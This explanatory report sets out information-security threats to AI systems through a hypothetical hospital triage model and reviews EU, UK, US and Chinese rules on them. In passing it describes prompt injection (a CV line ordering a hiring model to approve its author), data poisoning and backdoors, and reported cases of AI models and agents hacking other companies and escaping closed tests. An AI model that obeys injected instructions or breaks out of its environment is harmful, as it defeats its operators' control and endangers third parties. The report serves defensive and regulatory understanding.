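# Information security requirements in AI development and deployment

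## What has to be protected in an AI system, and from whom

Information security is the protection of information and computer systems against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. In an AI system, this includes protecting the trained model, the data and code used to build it, the text people enter and the answers they receive. Most of the practice comes from ordinary computer security. Some of it is new, because machine-learning models fail in ways that other software does not, and because lawmakers and standards bodies have begun to demand protections specific to these models.

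In a hypothetical example, a firm trains a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. A hospital uses the model to sort patients' messages, so that a nurse sees the one about chest pain before the one about a repeat prescription. The firm is the provider, which develops the model and puts it on the market, and the hospital is the deployer, which uses the model in its own work. This arrangement is fairly ordinary. Dartmouth's *AI Helps Streamline Patient Portal Messages* (2025) describes language models that researchers trained on real patient queries to rank messages by urgency. TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* covers a sorting tool in use at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, where clinicians in a central hub handle the messages.

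### From data collection to daily use

International frameworks differ in how they divide an AI system's life into stages. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses five: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

The first thing to protect in the hospital's model is its data. The firm collects text from the public web, and the hospital supplies several years of old messages, each labelled with the urgency a nurse gave it. Anyone who steals those messages gets medical secrets, with names attached unless someone has removed them. The Dartmouth team anonymised its messages and kept them on servers with no network connection. Nobody can isolate the public web in this way, so an attacker can plant a page there for the firm to collect. Tampering with training data to make the trained model misbehave is called data poisoning. The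 UK government warns that developers will probably discover it only after training, if at all. It asks them to record where and when they obtained public data so that they can at least check later whether a reported attack affected their data.

During training, the firm's computers process the data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. An intruder could copy the weights, or the training code and the research know-how in it. An intruder could also tamper with the training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists what an attacker might control at this stage: part of the data, its labels, the weights, or the code, including libraries that outsiders wrote. Control of any of these can be enough to leave a backdoor,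 hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A cruder attacker could halt the run and leave expensive hardware idle.

The firm then tests the model on messages it held back from training. These messages are as private as the ones used for training, and anyone who can edit them or the test scores can get a bad model approved.

At release, the firm can give the hospital a copy of the weights, but then the hospital's computer department has to guard that copy while the firm guards its own. Or the firm can keep the weights and let the hospital's software send messages to its servers through an application programming interface (API), but then patients' messages leave the building and the sorting stops whenever the firm's servers go down. If the firm sends the weights, the UK government wants it to publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file,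 so that the hospital can check that nobody swapped the file on the way.

In daily use, the model receives text from anyone with a patient account. The hospital adds a system prompt (the standing instructions that tell the model what counts as urgent) and perhaps parts of the patient's record. An attacker can write instructions to the model into a message, clog the queue with a flood of messages, or question the model repeatedly to learn what was in its training data. Updates reopen the earlier risks, which is why the UK government recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. Retiring the system also requires care, since a forgotten server may still hold the messages, the settings and a working copy of the weights.

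### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort these harms under three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or copy something. Integrity means that nobody has altered it without permission and that it still does what its owners intend. Availability means that authorised people can use it when they need to. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on machine learning along similar lines. Specialists in that field tend to write "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and they mean the secrecy of the model as well as the privacy of the people in its data.

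How much each security property matters depends on the asset. For model weights, confidentiality matters most because its loss is permanent. A firm can restore deleted weights from a backup, but it cannot take back a leaked copy. Integrity matters too, because a person reading the weights would see only a list of numbers and not notice a change.

The training data consists of old patient messages, which need confidentiality above all, and web text, which was already public and so mainly needs integrity. Availability matters less from day to day, but a firm that has lost its training data cannot retrain the model or investigate a suspected poisoning.

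Code contains the firm's research methods, which competitors would like to read. It also runs with access to every other asset, so a malicious change to it can undo the protection of all of them. If the code that serves the model crashes, the hospital's sorting stops.

Patients' messages in the prompts are medical records and need the same secrecy. The hospital's standing instructions need less secrecy but much more protection against tampering, because changing one sentence affects how the model sorts every later message, even if the weights stay the same. For this reason, the UK government recommends keeping an audit log of changes to system prompts.

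Failures in the model's outputs affect the patient directly. Marking a heart attack as routine is a loss of integrity, and delivering a correct rating a day late is a loss of availability. Attackers can target availability directly with what Vassilev and colleagues call energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to send the model queries. Outputs also need confidentiality because a rating reveals something about the patient and answers can contain fragments of training data.

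The three properties also conflict. A model on a disconnected machine in a locked room is very hard to steal, but a hospital can't use it. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, assumes that commercial models must stay reachable online and treats this as a hard limit on how far a developer can isolate them.

### Security and robustness

Security assumes an opponent. Robustness is the broader ability of a system to keep performing correctly despite errors, unusual inputs or changed conditions, whether or not anyone intended them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images differ slightly from those in the training data, so a model that used to work well may misread them, even though nobody has attacked it. For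 the message sorter, the equivalent might be a redesigned web form that cuts messages off after a few hundred characters.

Robustness and cybersecurity overlap because the same weakness can be triggered by accident or on purpose. If odd spelling causes a model to make mistakes, a patient with shaking hands can accidentally trigger the same fault that an attacker would exploit. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err, and adversarial robustness is resistance to such inputs. Nolte and colleagues count adversarial robustness as part of cybersecurity. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks under cybersecurity, while its AI Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, a split they call artificial.

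Some cases are hard to classify as attacks. Nolte and colleagues describe feedback loops, in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives, as when film recommendations shape what viewers come to like. Patients who learn that the words "chest pain" bring a faster reply will start to use them. They do this deliberately and it makes the sorting worse, but few hospitals would call it an attack.

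The distinction between accidents and attacks still matters for testing. If the model rates 99.9 per cent of ordinary messages correctly, the hospital can estimate how many errors to expect in a month. That figure is little help in predicting how many errors an attacker could cause, because an attacker will look for messages the model rates incorrectly and send only those.

### What machine learning adds

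In conventional software a programmer writes each rule, and a reviewer who finds a bad one can correct that line. The message sorter has no written rule for chest pain. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights learned from data, so a flaw usually has no single location to repair. Vassilev and colleagues note that designers in modern cryptography can often prove a method secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Developers therefore adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack technique may defeat them.

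A second difference is how instructions reach the model. A database can keep its commands apart from the data that users type in, and careful developers rely on that separation. A language model receives the hospital's instructions and the patient's message as one run of text and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a prompt injection attack in which a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruitment tool's model to approve it, and the model may comply. The hospital's sorter has the same weakness, since any patient can write a sentence that reads like an order from the hospital. David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate the problem, because the model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

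The file containing a model's weights also needs protection, because it is the product of everything the firm spent on data, research and computing. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring. Size gives the largest models some protection, because a file of several terabytes is slow to move and its theft is easier to notice. A hospital's model may be too small to have this protection. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) reports that a specially trained model with 8 billion weights outperformed a general one with 120 billion at ranking patient messages by urgency. At two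 bytes per weight, the smaller model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

### Most break-ins are still ordinary

An attacker who wants the patient messages may need none of this. The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, the DBIR. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited software flaw, which displaced stolen credentials as the most common entry point for the first time in the study's 19 years. Credential abuse was the way in for 13 per cent of breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, but it occurred at some point in 39 per cent, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

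The victims already knew about many of the flaws, or should have. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers already exploit, and that the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, before the recent surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws, which will probably add to the backlog of repairs.

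AI companies are subject to the same kinds of theft as other companies. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins at Fireworks, which runs AI infrastructure for more than 10,000 customers. In one, a criminal group stole billing information and "secrets", the digital keys that let programs and users into other systems. In the other, intruders came in through an outside cloud company and took datasets. Some customers of Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks, were also affected. A hospital could similarly have its data stolen from a company it has never heard of. Verizon found that a third party was involved in 48 per cent of all breaches.

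### Who attacks

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use a scale of five classes of attacker that RAND first drew up for its work on weights, where each class has a matching security level. They measure an attacker by people, time and money:

- an amateur, with several days and up to $1,000;
- a capable professional looking for easy targets, with several weeks and up to $10,000;
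- a criminal syndicate or industrial spying outfit of about ten professionals, with several months and up to $1 million;
- a state service running a standard operation, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million;
- a leading state pursuing a top priority, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

These attackers want different things. The amateur probably finds the hospital by accident, while scanning the internet for exposed passwords. Criminals want messages they can use for extortion. A state service has little interest in how a hospital sorts prescription requests, but it may want the firm's weights or the messages of one particular patient. The least capable attackers deserve more attention than their budgets suggest, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even an amateur could exploit exposed credentials and misconfigured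 systems.

An insider threat is harm from people with legitimate access, whether they act willingly, by mistake or under pressure. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher can do harm without a hacking team. RAND puts them beside the criminal syndicates, since defending against either costs about the same. Mistakes may be the larger part of the problem. Unlike weights, research know-how isn't stored in a single file that can be locked up, and the experts worried most about leaks through people, including employees who let something slip in conversation or in a conference talk. At the hospital, the more likely mistake is a receptionist pasting a patient's message into an unapproved chatbot. Verizon ranks the use of such tools third among the non-malicious activities that leak data.

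The scale does not cover one recent kind of intruder, an AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI said that two of its own models had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company (The Irish Times, *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue*, 2026).

### Residual risk

No organisation can afford to defend against every attacker on that list, so each decides how far up the list to go. The risk that remains after the chosen protections are in place is called residual risk. The UK government tells developers and deployers to expect a higher level of it in AI systems. It also requires developers who find a threat they cannot resolve to tell the deployer, who must then tell the users. David C argues that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the residual risk from prompt injection.

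The hospital's risk depends largely on how it uses the ratings. A manipulated rating would make a patient wait some hours longer if the model only orders a queue that nurses read to the end each day, but it could kill someone if the software closes "routine" messages unread. This choice requires no new security technology, and it probably affects the residual risk more than any filter the firm could add. The table pairs each asset in the example with its main threat.

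| Asset | Main threat | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Theft of a complete copy | Confidentiality |
| Research know-how | Leaks through staff, documents and conversation | Confidentiality |
| Patient messages used for training | Theft, or leakage through the model's answers | Confidentiality |
| Public training data | Data poisoning | Integrity |
| Code and outside components | Malicious changes, including backdoors | Integrity |
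| Prompts | Prompt injection through a patient's message | Integrity |
| Outputs | Wrong urgency ratings, by manipulation or by fault | Integrity |
| The running service | Overload or outage | Availability |

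## What laws, codes and standards require

The law limits how much residual risk the firm and the hospital may accept. European Union law already imposes binding duties on developers and users of AI, but states them in general terms. Codes and technical standards, most of them voluntary, set out specific controls for meeting those duties. California and New York instead require the largest developers to publish a security plan and follow it. All these rules require protection that suits the risk, not a system that never fails, and most of the legal argument is about how much protection that is.

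### Article 15: high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, places strict duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the European Commission's online copy, *Article 15*, the duty about faults is worded differently from the duty about attacks.

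Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, both inside the system and in its surroundings. For the message sorter, these would include the redesigned web form that cuts messages short. "As possible" could mean everything that engineering allows, or everything that a sensible provider would do at a reasonable cost. The paragraph does not mention cost, so a regulator could adopt the stricter reading. The paragraph requires both technical and organisational measures, and gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must eliminate harmful feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible.

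The first sentence of paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. It lacks the qualifier "as possible", so on its own it would read as an absolute duty. The next sentence softens it by requiring technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The firm could therefore justify lighter protection for the hospital where nurses read the queue to the end than for the one where the software closes messages unread, but it could not justify selling the lighter version to both.

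The meaning of "unauthorised third party" is less clear. A patient who hides instructions in a message probably qualifies, because they have permission to write to the hospital but not to reorder its queue. A disgruntled engineer at the firm may not qualify, because they have legitimate access. The sentence also covers only changes to the system, which excludes copying the patient messages. Such theft is covered only by the list of attacks at the end of the paragraph.

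That list covers data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. It does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits its description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. Only the first of these verbs is about keeping attacks out, so the drafters evidently expected some to get through. In the message sorter, the firm might prevent attacks by filtering out text that resembles an instruction. It might detect one by noticing that the ratings of one kind of message have shifted, and respond by handing the queue back to the nurses. It would then resolve the problem by correcting the model or its data. The Act does not define "control for", which most naturally means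 limiting the harm from an attack that remains possible, for instance by having a nurse glance at every message rated routine.

Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require the same for robustness or security, although it requires the Commission to encourage the development of robustness benchmarks. A hospital comparing two products may therefore find an accuracy figure for each but no comparable information about how well each resists attack.

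### Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. It presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55(1)(d), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty also covers physical security at data centres, such as guards and locks.

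The Act does not define "adequate". The nearest thing to a definition is in Recital 115, part of the Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. It says protection should take into account accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. The last item is broad enough to make jailbreaking a model a cybersecurity matter, even though the user has not broken into any computer. The recital also mentions algorithms and data sets alongside model weights, so a developer that secures its weights but leaves its research methods on an open server would struggle to show that its protection is adequate.

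Article 55 requires the provider of a model used in thousands of products to protect it from attackers, but has no equivalent of the robustness duty in Article 15. The explicit duty to make sure a high-risk system withstands ordinary faults falls on whoever puts the model into that system.

### Dates and enforcement

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley attributes the delay mainly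 to the lack of finished technical standards, without which companies could not have known how to prove compliance.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. According to Cooley, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. Cooley also gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. That deadline appears to be part of the rule for systems already on the market, so a public hospital buying a new system should not rely on it.

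The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

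The first formal step came on 24 August, when the AI Office wrote to providers of general-purpose models and put additional questions about Article 55 to those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the security questions were mainly about how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing a model. Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer the security questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv reports that over 30 received the copyright questions, but that only some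 of the most advanced developers received the security questions. Euractiv's account fits better with Mätzler's, since few companies have a model with systemic risk.

The Commission's tone hardened after several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into real companies' systems. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said recalls were possible in extreme cases. A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The steps reported so far are requests for information, not fines or recalls. According to Euractiv, a company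 that ignores such a request receives another and can then be fined for not answering.

Staffing may limit enforcement. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. National authorities will have to enforce much of the law on high-risk systems, and they have been slow to organise. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

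### How the EU Code of Practice fills in "adequate"

Until a European standard exists for Article 55, providers may rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Those that do not must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission released its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary and says its safety chapter may shape what the world expects of leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, while Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

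Commitment 6 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, covers security. A developer first writes a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its protections should withstand. The goal must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the developer expects given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code sets no minimum on a scale such as RAND's and does not explicitly name state services. A developer that expects no attention from a leading intelligence agency can therefore set a lower goal, and it would be up to the AI Office to challenge that expectation.

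The developer then has to meet its goal with the controls in Appendix 4. Each entry pairs an objective with a measure. For example, to account for every stored copy of the weights, the developer keeps a secure internal register of all the devices and places that hold one. A developer may use a different measure, but it must still achieve the objective. It may also phase in the controls as its models become more capable.

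The most detailed entries in the appendix protect unreleased weights. "Unreleased" here must mean that the public cannot download the weights, because the commitment lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes them. Developers must encrypt stored weights as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. Copying weights to a device that the company does not manage must trigger an alert. Only explicitly authorised people and software may access the weights, and the developer must review these authorisations at least every six months. The appendix also suggests limiting how quickly data can leave any interface connected to the weights, so that stealing them takes longer.

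The appendix requires background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights or who might reasonably obtain such access. It also requires training in how to recognise and report insider threats, and periodic tests of personnel integrity. It counts the model itself as an insider, and developers must run models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep the models from copying their own weights to the outside.

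A single line on training data requires developers to check it "for indications of tampering", but sets no method or threshold. The UK government has doubts about whether poisoning can be spotted in time, so such a check can give little assurance. The requirement for outside review is also fairly weak. The appendix provides for independent security reviews only if a developer's internal expertise is inadequate, and then as appropriate to the risk. The developer decides, at least at first, whether its expertise is adequate and what review the risk warrants.

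Before a model goes on the market, its provider must give the AI Office a report that sets out the Security Goal, the controls, how the controls meet the goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's study of model weight security. The provider must also justify each departure from the listed measures and include any available reports from outside security reviews. For its most capable models, it must generally update the report every six months. This makes it harder to rely on vague wording, because a regulator can compare the attackers a provider said it would withstand with the controls it put in place.

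### The UK code, the European standards and NIST

The UK government's AI security code sets out 13 principles, including staff awareness of AI threats, secure design, protection of assets and the supply chain, testing, monitoring, and safe disposal of data and models. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but even the requirements are voluntary because no statute makes them binding.

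ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the 13 principles into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a full European standard, EN 304 223. The standard divides the principles into provisions that an assessor can check individually. The British and ETSI texts cover many more organisations than the EU Code of Practice but contain much less on state-backed theft. A hospital could follow most of their provisions for deployers, whereas the EU code's Appendix 4 would have little relevance to it. The hospital could also write the standard into its contract with the firm, so that the firm would have to provide the controls it requires.

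Under the AI Act, a European standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only if it is a harmonised standard, meaning that European standards bodies drew it up at the Commission's request and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The candidate for the cybersecurity part of Article 15 is prEN 18282, a draft from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Following the draft may be sensible preparation, but providers get no presumption of conformity from it until the final version is listed, and then only for the duties it covers.

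In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to particular situations, such as an organisation using a language model as an assistant or developing models. An overlay is closer in form to Appendix 4 than to the UK principles, because it starts from numbered controls that many security departments already use. NIST's guidance does not bind private companies, but federal agencies must use the underlying catalogue for their own systems, so companies that sell to them often find these controls in their contracts.

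### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

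SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. A developer complies by keeping to the plan it publishes, however modest. Lawyers have a reason to prefer modest plans, because a developer that falls short of an ambitious one does not comply. Developers may leave out details to protect trade secrets and their own security, so the public version may reveal little. It probably should not describe the defences in full, because that would help a thief.

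The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections, including against sophisticated attackers. The state then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's, requiring developers to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The two state laws overlap enough with the European Code that developers can use one document to help comply with more than one of them. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has drafted a template framework that marks which passages derive from the Code and which from SB 53.

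Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public through interim measures. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee sets out what assessors look for, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document relies on numerical thresholds far more than the AI Act does. For example, developers should not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of the material sampled from it is illegal or harmful. The document also calls for separate training and operating environments and regular code audits. "Security" has a wider meaning in China than in Europe. Much of the testing concerns what the model says, including political content, and a good score does not show that the weights are hard for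 an intruder to copy.

| Text | Who it applies to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance |
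| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers and deployers that adopt them | Voluntary unless a contract requires them |
| prEN 18282 | Providers of high-risk systems | Draft, with no legal force yet |
| NIST profile and overlays | Organisations that adopt them | Voluntary for private companies |
| SB 53 | The largest frontier developers | Binding since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The largest frontier developers | Binding from January 2027 |
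| China's interim measures | Generative AI services offered to the public | Binding since August 2023 |

### What is exempt

Article 2 of the AI Act, printed as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency. The Omnibus now allows the Commission to limit some high-risk duties, including those in Article 15, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

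The most disputed exemption is for research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model that was supposed to stay in a closed test but broke into another company does not easily fit that definition.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the AI Act's duties on providers of advanced models run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as placing something on the market. The two positions can be partly reconciled. Once a company has released a model,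 the AI Office can reasonably ask how it protected the weights during training. If the company never releases the model, it is much harder to show that it has breached a provider's duty, since the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system or model on the market or into service. A developer that keeps an extremely capable model for internal use could therefore have the weakest legal duty to protect its weights.

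The Code of Practice exempts a model from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one that is free. As stronger open models are released, more closed models become exempt. Their providers must still comply with Article 55, which has no such exception.

Other rules have similar exemptions. The UK code does not cover academics who build systems only for research and will not deploy them. China's interim measures do not cover organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. SB 53's security clause exempts developers below a revenue threshold, even if the theft of their model weights would be just as dangerous.

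### The standard of care

The standard of care is the level of protection that a careful organisation would have provided in the same circumstances. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lists more of the factors that determine this level than the AI Act does. It requires organisations to choose security measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the purpose of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm would be. A breach is a reason to examine whether the measures were appropriate, but it does not prove that they were inadequate.

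In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-340/21 on a claim arising from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. Hackers had broken into the agency's systems, and personal data about more than six million people ended up on the internet. One of them sued for compensation, arguing that the agency had failed to protect her data. The Court held that a successful break-in does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate. National courts must assess the measures against the risks, and the organisation, not the victim, must prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court also held that an organisation does not escape liability merely because a criminal third party caused the damage, and that a person's well-founded fear of future misuse can count as harm.

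The judgment interprets the GDPR, so it binds courts on the hospital's patient messages but not on the AI Act. Its reasoning would transfer fairly easily because both laws refer to measures appropriate to the risk. Article 55 also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which must demonstrate that its own methods are adequate if it follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard. An organisation with sound defences may therefore lose a case because it has no records of them.

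Product liability law may soon raise similar questions. The EU's revised directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Gori pointed out to Soares that the directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. For an AI model, a court would have to decide whether it is enough that the company did not want this to happen, or whether the company must show what it did to prevent it. C-340/21 suggests, at least by analogy, that the company must show what it did.

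Nolte and colleagues object that the AI Act's terms are too vague to guide engineers and too hard to measure. Machine-learning researchers test robustness against a specified change in the input, such as noise of a given strength, and the score depends on the change they choose. The Act's phrase "as resilient as possible" specifies neither the change to test nor the score to reach. A provider can therefore test against mild disturbances, report good results and sincerely believe it complies. It may find out only after an incident that a regulator expected harsher tests.

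The case for flexible wording is that a precise rule would soon be wrong. Attacks change faster than legislation, and machine learning lacks security proofs, so lawmakers have no settled method to prescribe. A single fixed list of requirements would also be either useless for a company that trains the world's most capable models or excessive for a firm that sells hospitals a small sorting tool. A company could comply fully with the list while ignoring a new attack that everyone in its industry knew about, then cite the list in its defense in court.

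The Code of Practice shows that general duties can coexist with specific controls. The law stays general, the appendix supplies default measures, and a developer that departs from them must explain why. This answers much of Nolte and colleagues' objection for model weights, because a regulator can check encryption and access lists. It answers less of the objection for adversarial robustness, because there is no agreed measure to put in the appendix. The objection is strongest for the high-risk systems covered by Article 15, which will have no default measures until prEN 18282 or a similar standard is finished.

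### What the firm and the hospital owe

If the hospital is in the EU, the first legal question is whether the message sorter is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and a sorter that decides who gets urgent attention may fall under that entry. If it does, the duties start on 2 December 2027. The sorter could also be high-risk as medical device software that needs an outside assessment, in which case the duties start on 2 August 2028. A tool that only groups prescription requests by department might not be high-risk on either ground. The answer will depend largely on the intended purpose that the firm states in its instructions.

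Article 55 almost certainly does not apply to the firm. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the EU threshold. If the firm has built its product on a much larger company's model, that company has the Article 55 duty, and the firm can use the AI Office's complaint channel for downstream providers if it thinks the model's security falls short. The firm must still meet Article 15 for the finished system.

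Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital, as deployer, must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital substantially modifies the sorter or resells it under its own name, it becomes a provider and also takes over the Article 15 duties. Its computer department could make a substantial modification without realising it, for example by retraining the model on last year's messages.

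The GDPR already applies to the patient messages, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. If someone steals them, the hospital will have to show why it chose this firm, what it sent over the API, who could read the messages and what it had told the receptionist about unapproved chatbots. The firm will need its own records of its part of the processing. Both should write these things down before any break-in, because a court will be sceptical of a risk assessment written afterwards.

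## Protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

The European Code of Practice and the new laws in California and New York all single out unreleased model weights. Nobody can take back a leaked copy, so nearly all the protection has to come beforehand.

### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

A company can cancel a stolen password because its server checks passwords at every login, but a stolen copy of model weights can run on any suitable hardware without contacting the company that trained the model. A court can punish the thief and order the destruction of every known copy, but nobody can show that no other copy exists. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

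The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because they run on the developer's servers and are not part of the weights. A developer that sells access through its own service can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests with separate filtering programs, keep logs and close accounts. Two Anthropic models from mid-2026 show how much can depend on these safeguards. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company limited Claude Mythos 5 to invited users because of its hacking abilities. It sold Fable 5, which has identical weights but broader filters, to the public. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have had Mythos 5.

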